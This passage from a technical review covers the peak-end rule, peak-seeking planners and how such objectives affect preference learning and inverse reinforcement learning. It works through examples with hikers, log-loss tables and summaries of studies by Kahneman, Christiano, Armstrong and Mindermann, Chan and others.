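Most of the evidence, including the colonoscopy studies, concerns memory. In *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) showed 32 people pleasant and unpleasant film clips. Each clip had two versions, one three times as long as the other. The peak and final ratings predicted how people judged a clip afterwards, but its length didn't.

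The cold-water experiment also tested which trial people would choose to repeat. Its result is clear, although each person made only a simple choice between two trials. The colonoscopy trial is closer to ordinary life, but its evidence on return rates is weak, and patients also had medical reasons to return or stay away.

*Decision-making with distorted memory* (Mitsokapas and Harris, 2021) models what could happen if people chose by remembered peaks. Its agent repeatedly chooses between two options and remembers only the best outcome from each. If the agent's best meal was a 9 at one café and a 6 at another, then under the paper's choice rule, with a noise level of 1, it returns to the first café 95% of the time. Each visit is another chance to beat the 9, so the preference tends to strengthen. One lucky meal early on can keep the agent going back to the café that is worse on average. When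 outcomes follow an exponential distribution, an ideal amount of randomness lets the agent break out of this pattern.

None of these experiments measured how people act from moment to moment, and Kahneman and colleagues doubted that the rule would apply to such behaviour. They thought that students who chose to repeat the longer trial would still take their hand out of the water if someone offered them a dry towel after 60 seconds. They didn't test this, but it is plausible, and it would mean that the same person acts on one preference during a trial and another when choosing which trial to repeat.

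Like the student with the towel, a person showing a robot how to load a dishwasher chooses each movement during the task, with no finished episode to look back on. Fond memories could influence which task or route they choose, but the studies of memory don't show that they would pursue a peak while doing the task. Modelling them as a peak-seeker therefore requires separate evidence about actions.

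### What the extremal planner leaves out

The extremal planner resembles the people in the psychological studies mainly in neglecting duration. It gives no special weight to the ending, and it treats the highest reward as the peak, even when the most intense moment is the worst one. The table compares it with a person who gives equal weight to the most intense moment and the ending. Each step of the cold-water trials lasts half a minute, discomfort is rounded and entered as a negative reward, and nothing after the trial counts.

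| Episode | Rewards | Extremal planner, α close to 1 | Average of peak and ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising route | 3, 5, 5 | 5 | **5** |
| Spike route | 0, 9, 0 | **9** | 4.5 |
| Heavy loss, then a gain | −100, 9 | **9** | −45.5 |
| Small gain, then nothing | 8, 0 | 8 | **4** |
| Short cold-water trial | −8, −8 | −8 | −8 |
| Long trial, milder at the end | −8, −8, −6 | **−6** | **−7** |
| Long trial, milder at the start | −6, −8, −8 | **−6** | −8 |

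Unlike the extremal planner, a hiker who follows the peak-end rule chooses the rising route, as a cumulative hiker would, because the spike route ends on a dull leg. The hiker would choose the spike route only if the peak had more than 5/9 of the weight. The peak-end rule and the extremal planner also treat the heavy loss differently, because the peak-end rule counts it as the peak.

The extremal planner and the peak-end rule both rank the longer cold-water trial above the shorter one. The extremal planner does so because the milder half-minute is the best moment, wherever it comes. Under the peak-end rule, the milder half-minute improves the trial's rating only if it comes at the end. An experiment that moved it to the start could therefore distinguish the two models.

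The extremal planner also chooses actions based on future rewards, whereas the peak-end rule describes how people judge past experiences. The planner may still be a useful model of how some people plan, but the cold-water and colonoscopy results don't directly support it.

### People who rate or correct machines

Memory matters more for people who judge a machine's behaviour after watching it. In *preference learning*, a person compares two trajectories, often as short video clips, and a program looks for a reward function that explains the choices. The standard model, which Christiano and colleagues used in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), adds up the estimated rewards in each clip. If the sums are S₁ and S₂, the model gives the first clip a probability of

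e^(S₁) / (e^(S₁) + e^(S₂))

of being the one the person prefers. A lead of 2 in the sum gives a probability of 88%.

A rater who follows the peak-end rule can cause a model that adds up rewards to learn the wrong ones. Suppose the rater scores the three steps of one clip 5, 5 and 5, and a second clip has the same steps followed by a 3. The average of peak and ending is 5 for the first clip and 4 for the second, so the rater prefers the shorter clip. The model can fit this preference only by giving the extra step a negative reward, although the rater mildly liked it.

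There is some evidence that observers judge this way. In the first colonoscopy study, doctors and nurses also judged each patient's overall discomfort, without seeing the patient's ratings. Kahneman and colleagues report that the worst and final moments dominated these judgements too, and that duration was unrelated to them. This may not apply to people watching a robot arm move a cup, which is quite different from watching a patient in pain.

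The psychology suggests several precautions. Using clips of equal length prevents the error in the example, because no clip can lose just by having an extra step. Shorter clips leave less room for the peak, the average and the ending to differ. Raters can also give marks while they watch, as the colonoscopy patients did, or look at a graph of those marks before giving an overall verdict. Back's results suggest that more specific questions may also help. A designer would need to check that each precaution works for the task, since none of these studies involved people rating machines.

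Corrections give information about a person's view before the episode is over. Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used 876 corrections by 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. (This is a different Wang from the one behind the planning methods described earlier.) The people could stop the arm at any time and redirect it. Wang compared two assumptions about how they valued its behaviour before they stepped in:

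- *Decreasing*: the value falls steadily until the correction.
- *Peak-and-drop*: the value rises to a peak and then falls until the correction.

The peak-end rule inspired the second assumption. Because nobody can observe the moment of the peak, the program estimated it together with the value function. Wang then tested how well each version identified the person's goal and predicted the time left before the correction. Lower numbers are better in both columns. These results come from when Wang was choosing between versions of the models. The goal results are averaged over 30 runs, and the time results over several forecasting settings.

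| Assumption | Error in the inferred goal (KL divergence) | Error in the predicted time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Decreasing | **0.16** | **0.94** |
| Peak-and-drop | 0.24 | 1.11 |

The steady decline also did better on both tests in the final comparison. But this doesn't test the peak-end rule, which concerns how people combine moments into an overall judgement. A person whose view of the robot falls steadily could still judge the whole episode by its best or worst moment. Peak-and-drop also requires every trajectory to have a peak followed by a sizeable drop, so it fits badly when the robot gets worse from the start. Wang's score for a whole trajectory is the average value of its steps, so it gives the peak no extra weight.

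To test this directly, an experimenter could show raters pairs of clips that differ in their peak but match in everything else that might matter. For example, a clip whose steps have values 2, 8, 2, 4 and one whose steps have values 2, 5, 5, 4 have the same length, sum, worst moment, beginning and ending. If raters consistently preferred the first, that would suggest they give the peak extra weight. The experimenter would need to measure the value of each step separately, for instance by asking other people to rate the steps one at a time.

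### An error to correct or a value to respect

Kahneman and colleagues call choosing the longer cold-water trial a mistake. The choice violates *temporal monotonicity*, the principle that adding pain to an episode can only make it worse. The students didn't mention any advantage that would justify the extra half-minute, and most misremembered the longer trial as less uncomfortable overall. After comparing the durations, one student said the choice didn't seem to make much sense.

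Choosing the longer trial could be justified if a better memory is worth 30 seconds of mild pain. A bad memory can trouble a person for years, and Redelmeier and colleagues note that some memories are worth improving for this reason alone. But Kahneman and colleagues don't think this explains the students' choice. They think the students trusted their memories of which trial had been less unpleasant, and that those memories were wrong.

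A gentler ending can also be worthwhile for someone who cares only about the total. If an extra minute of mild discomfort brings a patient back for a test that finds cancer early, it may prevent far more suffering than it causes. The patient's better health then justifies the extra minute, even if peaks and endings have no special value.

The case for respecting these judgements is stronger when people care about the shape of an experience. A climber may know how many cold, dull hours a summit takes and still think that one view from the top makes the trip worthwhile. The people who preferred the shorter happy life may likewise have cared about how a life ends, and they were not misremembering anything. Calling their preference an error because it conflicts with a sum assumes that the sum is the right measure, which is the point in dispute.

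Kahneman and colleagues point out that few patients would agree in advance to extra pain just to improve a memory, yet people who have been through both versions tend to choose the longer one. We usually trust people who have tried both options, but here the experience produces the faulty memory. Kahneman and colleagues leave open which preference should take priority.

To check whether their choice was a mistake, an experimenter could show the students a graph of both trials, point out that the longer one contains all of the shorter one, and let them choose again. Students who switch were probably making an error by their own standards. A climber who sees every cold hour on a similar graph and still wants the summit has a preference that a summed reward would misrepresent.

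## Inferring a reward from someone who may seek peaks

*Reward inference*, which computer scientists also call inverse reinforcement learning, means estimating a reward function from the behaviour of a person or agent, called the *demonstrator*. It is useful when people can do a task more easily than they can write down a score for it. Economists developed a closely related method called dynamic discrete choice, mainly to predict how people would respond to changes such as a new car tax. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both.

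Researchers in both areas usually assume that the demonstrator maximises an expected sum of discounted rewards. A climber who only wants to reach the summit doesn't fit that assumption, so an observer who relies on it can badly misjudge the climber's rewards.

### From behaviour to probabilities

The Bayesian version of reward inference has four steps:

1. List the candidate reward functions and give each a prior probability.
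2. Choose a planner, which says how the demonstrator would act under each candidate.
3. For each candidate, calculate the *likelihood*, the probability that this planner would produce the observed behaviour.
4. Multiply each prior by its likelihood, then divide by the total so that the results add up to 1.

With θ for a candidate, steps 3 and 4 are Bayes' rule:

P(θ | behaviour) = P(behaviour | θ) · P(θ) / Σ P(behaviour | θ′) · P(θ′).

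The likelihood of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of its actions. The probabilities of chance events in the environment multiply every candidate's likelihood by the same factor, so they cancel when candidates are compared.

Modeling the demonstrator as a planner that never makes mistakes is risky in step 3, because a single slip would give the true reward a probability of zero. Most researchers therefore use the *Boltzmann model*, in which the probability of an action is proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the action's value and β is how strongly the demonstrator prefers better actions. At β = 0 the choice is random, and at very large β it is nearly perfect. Rawat and Rust describe another way to read the formula, in which the demonstrator makes no mistakes but acts on considerations that the observer can't see.

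Chan and colleagues carry out the exact calculation for small random problems with 64 candidate rewards, but it becomes difficult for larger problems. Gleave and Toyer (2022) report in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the Bayesian approach has only worked in fairly simple environments. The maximum-entropy approach, which estimates one reward function instead of a probability for each, has scaled much further. Rawat and Rust cite a Google Maps route-preference model with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million trips.

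The basic maximum-entropy method, however, relies on rewards being summed. It searches for a policy that encounters each feature of the environment, such as a summit, as often on average as the demonstrator does. If the reward is a weighted sum of those features, equal averages guarantee equal expected totals but not equal expected peaks. One hiker may visit a single summit with a reward of 10 on every walk, while another tosses a coin and visits either two such summits or none. Both average one summit per walk, but their expected peaks are 10 and 5.

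### One choice under two assumptions

Suppose a hiker can take a steady route, which gives a reward of θ on each of three legs, or a spike route, which gives 0, 9 and 0. An observer knows about the 9 but not the value of θ, which is equally likely to be 2, 4, 6 or 8. The hiker takes the spike route.

A cumulative hiker who never makes mistakes would do this only if 3θ is less than 9, so θ must be 2. A peak-seeker would do it at every θ, so the choice says nothing about θ. With a Boltzmann model of strength 1, the results are less absolute:

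| θ | Chance of taking the spike, cumulative | Probability of θ afterwards | Chance of taking the spike, peak-seeker | Probability of θ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.953 | 95.2% | 0.999 | 27.2% |
| 4 | 0.047 | 4.7% | 0.993 | 27.0% |
| 6 | 0.0001 | 0.01% | 0.953 | 25.9% |
| 8 | 0.0000003 | 0.00003% | 0.731 | 19.9% |

Now suppose the hiker is a peak-seeker and the true value of θ is 8. The usual measure of error is the *log loss*, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the inference gives to the true reward, measured in nats. Assuming a cumulative objective gives a log loss of about 15.0 nats, and assuming a peak objective gives about 1.6. An observer who ignored the choice and kept the prior would have a log loss of 1.39 nats.

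The correct assumption does slightly worse than the prior because the hiker happened to make the choice least characteristic of θ = 8. At that θ, a Boltzmann peak-seeker takes the steady route 27% of the time, and when it does, the log loss is only 0.19. The expected loss at θ = 8 is therefore about 1.23, lower than the prior's.

If the observer assumes a cumulative hiker, watching more walks will make them more certain of the wrong answer, θ = 2. The hiker will take the spike on about 73% of walks, and of the four candidates, θ = 2 comes closest to predicting that rate for a cumulative hiker.

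The size of the error depends heavily on β. The 15 nats are the difference between the two sums, 24 and 9, multiplied by β = 1. At β = 0.1, the cumulative assumption has a log loss of about 2.1, which is still worse than the prior but far below 15. Assuming a noisier demonstrator limits the damage from a wrong objective, but also means learning less from each choice if the objective is right.

Reversing the rewards reverses which hiker is easier to read. Let the steady route give 3 on each of three legs and the spike give a single θ. A cumulative hiker who makes no mistakes always takes the steady route, because its sum of 9 is higher than any possible θ, so the choice reveals nothing. A peak-seeker takes the spike unless θ is 2. Since that splits the four candidates into one and three, the choice reveals on average

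−¼ log₂ ¼ − ¾ log₂ ¾ ≈ 0.81 bits,

out of the 2 bits needed to identify θ. In the first example, the cumulative hiker's choice revealed 0.81 bits and the peak-seeker's revealed none. Neither objective is easier to read in general, since it depends on which comparisons the environment offers.

With noisy choices at β = 1, the cumulative hiker in the reversed example reveals 0.11 bits instead of none, because the hiker sometimes chooses the spike and does so more often as θ approaches 9. The peak-seeker reveals 0.33 bits instead of 0.81.

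### Changes to the reward that leave behaviour the same

Some reward functions lead to identical behaviour, so observing that behaviour cannot tell them apart. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) catalogues these ambiguities for demonstrators who maximise a discounted sum of rewards. The ambiguities are different for demonstrators who maximise the peak reward. The table assumes no discounting and a demonstrator who makes no mistakes.

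| Change to the reward | Best policy for the sum | Best policy for the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply every reward by the same positive number | Same | Same |
| Add the same constant to every reward | Same if all routes are equally long | Same |
| Square every reward (none negative) | Can change | Same without chance, can change with it |
| Potential-based shaping | Same | Can change |
| Replace a leg's reward with a gamble that has the same average | Same | Can change |
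| Lower a reward that isn't the highest on its route | Can change | Same without chance |

*Potential-based shaping* assigns a number Φ, the potential, to each state and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to each reward. Designers use it to give a learning agent hints along the way. With γ = 1, the agent gains a state's potential on arrival and loses it on departure. If the potential is zero at the end, the total reward of every route from the same start changes by the same amount, so a cumulative agent's preferences stay the same.

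This changes the peak. For example, the level route has rewards of 4, 4 and 4. If the state after its first leg has a potential of 6 and all other states have a potential of 0, the first reward becomes 4 + 6 = 10, the second becomes 4 − 6 = −2, and the third stays at 4. The sum is still 12, but the peak rises from 4 to 10, so a peak-seeker who used to take the spike for its 9 now takes the level route.

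An observer who assumes the sum can't tell 4, 4, 4 from 10, −2, 4, and might pass on either version. That is harmless if the next program also adds up rewards, but not if it seeks peaks. (Someone who wants to give hints to a peak-seeking agent can apply shaping to the improvement payments described earlier, since those are an ordinary sum.)

Gambles cause a similar problem. Suppose a leg gives a certain 5 under one reward function, and 10 in sunshine or 0 in fog, at even odds, under another. Its expected reward is 5 under both, so a cumulative hiker's choices can't distinguish them. For a peak-seeker whose best reward so far is 4, the expected peak after the leg is 5 under the first function and 7 under the second. Skalse and colleagues show that this ambiguity can also hurt an observer who correctly assumes the hiker maximizes the sum. If the observer learns the reward where fog comes half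 the time and uses it where fog is more common, the data put almost no limits on the learned reward's value for that leg.

When outcomes are certain, any increasing transformation of the rewards, not just squaring, leaves a peak-seeker's choices unchanged, so the observer learns only which peaks are higher. Choices under uncertainty also show how much higher they are. If the observer sees choices between enough different gambles, the only undetectable changes are multiplying every reward by a positive number and adding a constant. In a small environment with few gambles, many other transformations may also be undetectable.

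Discounting removes some of this freedom. With γ = 0.7, a peak-seeking hiker takes the spike. Adding 10 to every reward makes the discounted peak 13.3 for the spike and 14 for the level route, so the hiker takes the level route instead.

Mistakes can help the observer infer the scale of the reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that the scale can be inferred from a Boltzmann demonstrator whose β is known, but not from a perfect demonstrator. The same reasoning applies to peaks. At β = 1, a hiker picks a peak of 9 over one of 8 in 73% of cases, and a peak of 18 over one of 16 in 88%. If β is unknown, the observer can't infer the scale, because doubling every reward and halving β produces exactly the same behaviour.

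### What stays hidden below the peak

When nothing is random, a peak-seeker's choices depend only on the highest reward on each route. A peak-seeking hiker would behave the same way whether the spike's rewards were 0, 9, 0 or 8, 9, −100, because the rewards on the other legs can be anything up to the peak. A cumulative hiker's choices also leave the individual rewards uncertain, but a higher reward on one leg has to be offset by a lower reward on another.

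Behaviour after the peak is especially misleading. A peak-seeking hiker who has already collected the highest available reward, 9, has nothing left to gain and might sit in a dull car park until dark. An observer who assumes the hiker is maximising the sum of rewards will conclude that the hiker likes the car park at least as much as everything else nearby.

The observer can learn more by changing which legs are available. Closing the leg with the 9 makes another leg the highest on that route, and the hiker's next choice then depends on that leg. Losses are harder to detect this way, because a −100 is irrelevant as long as the same route has a better leg. The loss shows up on a walk with a single leg, where the sum and the peak are equal. The observer can therefore infer rewards from one-leg choices without assuming which of the two objectives the hiker has, provided that a leg is worth the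 same alone as in the middle of a walk.

How much the hidden rewards matter depends on why the person seeks peaks. If a climber doesn't care about the cold hours, someone planning the next trip can ignore them. But if the climber hates those hours and plans badly, a good guide needs to know how bad they are, which can't be inferred from the climber's choices.

### Inference for other objectives

A peak-seeker can also behave differently in the same place on different days. At the junction between the ridge and the forest, for example, the better path depends on the highest reward so far. Most inference methods assume that choices depend only on the current state, so they would treat this difference as noise.

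Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, raise the same difficulty for attitudes to risk. In their example, someone chooses between a safe €50 and a gamble that pays €150 or nothing. They expect most people who have earned nothing so far to take the €50, but most people who already have €1,000 to gamble. Their demonstrator maximises the expected value of U(total reward), where U is an increasing utility function, and they assume that the observer knows the rewards and needs to infer U.

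The peak doesn't fit this model because it isn't a function of the total. The rising route has a higher total than the spike but a lower peak. The two models also make different predictions. If each payment counts as a separate reward, a peak-seeker who has already received €1,000 in one payment doesn't care whether the next is €50 or €150.

Lazzati and Metelli prove that U has no effect on the best policy when nothing is random, so only choices under uncertainty can reveal it. Choices between fixed routes, however, can reveal whether someone is maximising the sum or the peak. Even with uncertainty, many utilities may fit the behaviour in one environment but predict different behaviour in another. Observing the same demonstrator in several environments reduces this problem and should also help to identify the objective.

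Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, keep the sum but let the reward depend on earlier events. They infer a *reward machine*, which moves between a limited number of memory states as events occur and sets the reward accordingly. They also add the history to each demonstration. In principle, a reward machine could represent a peak-seeker if there are only a few possible rewards, because it could store the best value so far and give reward only for improvements on it. The observer would then see a cumulative demonstrator with an unusual reward, and would have to recognise from the pattern of rewards that the demonstrator was seeking a peak.

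*Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) finds that standard inference cannot recover the rewards of demonstrators who maximise a concave function of how often they visit each state. The expected peak is outside this class too, unless the state includes the best reward so far, because visit frequencies do not determine it. The two hikers who each averaged one summit per walk had the same visit frequencies but different expected peaks.

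### Can an observer infer the objective too?

So far the observer has assumed a planner and inferred a reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens if both are unknown. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that turns that reward into that behaviour. The proof takes one line, because the planner can simply ignore the reward and always produce the behaviour. All of these pairs explain a hiker who takes the spike:

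- a peak-seeker, with 9 on the spike and 8 on each steady leg
- a cumulative planner, with 9 on the spike and 2 on each steady leg
- a planner that always takes the spike, with a reward of 0 everywhere
- a greedy planner, with a reward of 1 for whatever the hiker in fact does and 0 for everything else
- a planner that reverses the sign of every reward before seeking the peak, with −9 on the spike and −8 on each steady leg

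More data about the hiker won't rule out the last three, because each can be adjusted to fit any behaviour. This is harmless if we only want to predict what the hiker will do in familiar places, but it is a serious problem for a robot that tries to help by pursuing the inferred reward. Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever the robot does, its loss is at least half of the largest possible loss under some reward function that fits the hiker's behaviour.

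They show that preferring simpler explanations doesn't solve the problem, because the pairs with a trivial planner or a trivial reward are about as simple as any explanation of the behaviour can be, and reversing the signs in both planner and reward adds almost nothing to a description's length. They conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people want or how rational they are that can't come from behaviour alone.

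Armstrong and Mindermann also claim that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complicated than the trivial ones. This claim is weaker than the rest of their argument, and they offer it as a conjecture. Human biases are certainly complicated, yet an accurate account of them could still be the shortest description of what people do. A similar argument would cast doubt on whether simplicity can separate the laws of physics from the starting conditions of the universe, and few physicists would worry about that. But the explanation with reversed signs doesn't depend on the conjecture, so simplicity alone still isn't enough to distinguish what someone wants from what they want to avoid.

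Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried adding assumptions of this kind. All their methods assume that the demonstrator plans in the same way across similar tasks. But in every task, the same behavior also fits a demonstrator who minimizes the negated reward. The methods therefore also either assume that the demonstrator is close to optimal or include tasks whose reward the observer already knows.

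Most of the performance in their simulations depended on the extra assumption. One method, which learned the planner and the rewards together, started from a planner trained to imitate optimal behaviour. Acting on the rewards it inferred earned 86% of the maximum on average, compared with about 3% when the same method started without that training.

Assuming that a person's behaviour is near-optimal for the sum of rewards prejudges whether they seek peaks. If θ is 8, the spike's sum is 9 and the steady route's is 24, so a peak-seeking hiker who takes the spike looks far from optimal under the sum. An observer who requires near-optimal sums will therefore favour θ = 2. This bias doesn't arise when the rewards are known.

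Considering even a few possible planners also helps. Suppose the observer in the first example thinks the hiker is equally likely to be cumulative or peak-seeking, both with β = 1. This gives eight combinations of planner and θ. After the hiker takes the spike, the probability of a peak-seeker rises from 50% to 79%, and θ = 8 has a probability of 16%. Allowing for both objectives therefore gives a log loss of 1.86 nats, which is slightly worse than knowing the right objective but far better than 15.0.

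The 79% is weak evidence, because a cumulative hiker with θ = 2 would be almost as likely to make the same choice. The choice would have favoured the peak-seeker by a factor of only 1.05 if the observer had known that θ was 2, but by a factor of about 2.4 million if the observer had known that it was 8.

### Testing the objective by varying duration

An observer who knows the rewards can therefore test which objective a person follows by changing how long a good reward lasts while keeping the peaks fixed. Suppose the observer has learned from a hiker's one-leg choices that a pleasant view is worth 6, a magnificent one 9 and a dull leg 0. The hiker then chooses between two twelve-leg routes. One has the magnificent view on one leg, and the other has the pleasant view on n legs. All other legs are dull, including the last leg of each route, so the endings match.

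The table gives the chance that the hiker takes the route with the single 9.

| Legs with the 6 | Cumulative, β = 1 | Peak-seeker, β = 1 | Cumulative, β = 0.1 | Peak-seeker, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 57% | 57% |
| 2 | 5% | 95% | 43% | 57% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 95% | 29% | 57% |
| 10 | Nearly 0% | 95% | 0.6% | 57% |

As the pleasant view's duration n grows, a cumulative hiker gives up the reward of 9, while a peak-seeker's choices stay the same. This contrast doesn't depend on exact values for β or the rewards, as long as the pleasant view is better than a dull leg. If the view were worth nothing to the hiker, its duration would make no difference under either objective. A noisy demonstrator only means that longer durations are needed.

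The test can also measure how much weight a hiker gives to the sum and to the peak. If the score is (1 − λ) times the sum plus λ times the peak, the pleasant route scores 6n(1 − λ) + 6λ and the other scores 9. A hiker who starts to prefer the pleasant route when n passes 6 has a λ of 0.9.

Equal route lengths matter because a hiker who cares about the average would otherwise look like a peak-seeker. Both would prefer a single leg at 9 to ten legs at 6. Once dull legs bring the routes to the same length, the average and the sum rank them the same way.

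Steep discounting could also produce a flat result. If the 9 comes first and γ is below 1/3, even an endless series of 6s is worth less than 9. The experimenter can check this by moving the 9 to the second-to-last leg and starting the 6s at once. An impatient cumulative hiker will switch to the 6s, while a patient peak-seeker will still choose the 9. A very impatient peak-seeker would switch too, so this check works best on people who have shown some patience in other choices.

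Boredom is harder to exclude. If each further leg with the same view is worth only a third of the one before, the total never exceeds 9, however long the route. A cumulative hiker who gets bored then behaves just like a peak-seeker. This is a small example of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, since one explanation changes the reward and the other changes the planner. Paying in coins would avoid boredom, but probably almost nobody would take 9 coins over 60, and the result might be weak evidence about hikes. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people are likely to have different biases in different kinds of tasks. Using a different pleasant view on each leg, all rated equally beforehand, would reduce boredom and keep the choice about hikes.

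A flat result would not establish which kind of peak-seeker the hiker is, because the extremal planner also ignores duration. The choice between the ridge and the forest can distinguish the two kinds, because the extremal planner takes the forest even after a 6.

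## What happens when the demonstrator is modelled rightly or wrongly

The examples so far involve one hiker and a few candidate rewards. Chan and colleagues studied reward inference more systematically, using simulated people with eight kinds of bias, including that of the extremal planner. They compared an observer who knows the person's bias with one who wrongly assumes the person is a Boltzmann planner.

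The experiments used simulations because nobody knows a real person's true reward function, so inferences about it can't be checked. Asking people doesn't solve this, since the experimenter would need to know how people's biases affect their answers.

### Eight altered planners

The table shows which part of the Bellman equation each bias changes.

| Part that differs | Bias | Parameter |
|---|---|---|
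| Choice of the best action | Boltzmann noise | β: how strongly better actions win |
| Probabilities | Illusion of control | n: above 1 exaggerates likely outcomes, below 1 evens out the odds |
| Probabilities | Optimism or pessimism | ω: shifts probability towards good outcomes if positive, bad ones if negative |
| Size of rewards | Prospect bias | c: weight of losses, with gains and losses on a logarithmic scale |
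| Sum of reward and future value | Extremal | α: from the next reward towards the peak |
| Discounting | Myopic discount | γ: lower than the true discount factor |
| Discounting | Short horizon | h: number of steps the person looks ahead |
| Discounting | Hyperbolic discounting | k: how strongly the person favours rewards now over later ones |

### What an observer with the right model can learn

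The main experiment used 20 randomly generated problems, each with 10 states and 2 actions. Three states in each problem gave rewards, and each reward had four possible values, so there were 4³ = 64 candidate reward functions. An observer saw 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour and calculated the exact probability of each candidate. Before seeing any behaviour, the observer would have a log loss of ln 64, or about 4.16 nats.

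Given enough data, every bias except prospect bias had at least one setting at which the observer learned more from a biased person than from a rational one. The advantage grew with longer demonstrations. With 30-step demonstrations, the observer learned most from optimism with ω = 3.16, illusion of control with n = 0.1 and Boltzmann noise with β = 10.

The name of the second is misleading at n = 0.1, because the person then treats a 90% chance as about 55%, which is closer to feeling no control. When two outcomes are equally likely and one is worth 1 more than the other, the optimist gives the better one a 96% chance.

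The extremal planner also beat the rational one at its best α, though it wasn't among the top three. Chan and colleagues don't discuss this result separately. The best α was probably not very close to 1. These problems never end, and if an agent can get from any state to any other, a pure peak-seeker will eventually reach the highest reward whatever it does now. All its actions are equally good, so its choices reveal almost nothing about the rewards. With a somewhat lower α, reaching a high reward sooner is better, so the planner's route depends on the rewards. The result is therefore better evidence about impatient peak-seekers than about pure ones.

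The differences were statistically significant, but this is weak evidence that they were large, because the test used more than 800,000 data points from only 20 problems. The test also compared each bias at its best setting with a rational planner that had no setting to adjust.

A second experiment, on a 5 × 5 grid of slippery ice with holes and two rewarded squares, gave similar results. Falling into a hole carried a penalty of 10. For example, a rational person takes a detour around a hole to reach a reward of 4, whether the smaller reward nearby is worth 1 or 0. Someone who looks only five steps ahead goes for the smaller reward when it is worth 1, which shows that it isn't worth 0.

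### Why a bias can reveal more

The explanation is that a rational person may act the same way under many different rewards. *Mutual information* measures how much the behaviour depends on the reward:

I(θ; d(θ)) = H(θ) − H(θ | d(θ)).

Here θ is the reward function, and d(θ) is the policy that the planner d produces from it. H(θ) is the observer's initial uncertainty about the reward, and H(θ | d(θ)) is the average uncertainty left after seeing the whole policy. The second term is also the average log loss of an observer with the correct model, so no inference method can improve on the prior by more than the mutual information.

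Two propositions in the study show how much planners can differ in what their behaviour reveals about θ. One states that in some problems a rational planner reveals nothing while another planner reveals everything. Suppose there are six states, two actions and 64 possible values of θ, all positive. In every state, one action gives a reward of θ and the other gives none, so a rational agent always takes the first action, whatever θ is. A different planner could number the 64 values and use its choices in the six states to encode the number of the true value in binary. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this planner is contrived.

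The other proposition makes the same claim for the ordinary Boltzmann model. Suppose there is one state, where one action pays θ and the other pays 0. A rational agent always takes the first, while a Boltzmann agent takes it with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−βθ)),

which is different for every θ. An observer who knows β and this probability can work out θ exactly. But estimating a probability takes data. At β = 1, the probability is 95.3% for θ = 3 and 98.2% for θ = 4. If θ is really 4, the observer needs about 240 choices, on average, before the evidence favours 4 over 3 by 20 to 1.

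The extremal planner appears in neither proposition. The previous section's reversed example shows the same effect on a small scale, since a peak-seeker's choice revealed 0.81 bits and a cumulative hiker's revealed none.

### Merging into traffic

The third experiment was about short-sightedness and didn't involve peaks. A simulated driver tried to merge into the right lane, which held two slower cars, while keeping to a target speed. The observer had to infer which of four weights the driver gave to speed.

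| Steps the driver looks ahead | Log loss | Similarity of estimated and true reward | Score from acting on the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The driver who looked seven steps ahead merged between the two cars under all four weights, so its behaviour revealed almost nothing beyond the prior, whose log loss is ln 4, or 1.386. Drivers who looked fewer steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they put enough weight on speed, and merged otherwise.

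The last two columns come from a different inference method, which finds a single best estimate. Its search started from the true reward, which a real observer would not know. A poor estimate can still be good enough for the same task. When the similarity was only 0.350, acting on the estimate earned 0.856, on a scale where 1 is the best possible trajectory and 0 is driving straight ahead at constant speed.

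### Mistaking a bias for noise

Chan and colleagues then had the observer assume a Boltzmann planner with β = 10, whatever the person's real bias. This harmed the observer's inference far more than any difference between the biases did, and it could make the observer's estimate worse than the prior. In the grid, for example, someone who looks at most four steps ahead may go to the reward lower in the grid because the upper one is too far away to consider. An observer who assumes a Boltzmann planner concludes that the lower reward can't be much smaller than the upper one.

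The observer often did much better when it assumed the right type of bias with the wrong parameter than when it assumed Boltzmann noise. It also did better when it confused two kinds of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and a short horizon.

The previous section's choice between a spike route and a steady route worth θ per leg shows how this can work. Suppose the hiker is an extremal planner with α = 0.9 and β = 1. The table gives the log loss after one choice, averaged over the four values of θ and both choices.

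| Observer's assumption | Average log loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| Extremal, α = 0.9 (correct) | 1.25 |
| Extremal, α = 1 | 1.25 |
| Extremal, α = 0.7 | 1.32 |
| Cumulative, β = 0.1 | 1.35 |
| No inference, only the prior | 1.39 |
| Extremal, α = 0.5 | 1.59 |
| Cumulative, β = 1 | 4.90 |

A slightly wrong α makes little difference here, but an α of 0.5 already gives worse results than the prior. Assuming a cumulative objective does great harm at β = 1 but helps slightly at β = 0.1, because a lower β again limits the damage.

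An observer who assumes β = 10 is very confident, and that confidence may have caused some of the damage in the 2021 study's most striking result. An observer who assumed β = 0 would never do worse than the prior. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level* (2022), overestimating β was especially harmful, and fitting β to the person's behaviour helped even when the person had a systematic bias. Comparing the 2021 result with one from an observer who uses a fitted β would show how much of the damage came from assuming the wrong type of planner.

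Biases are also harder to benefit from than these results might suggest. The observer did exact inference on tiny problems, and each demonstrator had one known bias. Real people have several biases, some of which nobody has described. Chan and colleagues accept that an observer needs a precise model to benefit from irrationality. They suggest making the bias known by training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot, but they didn't test this.

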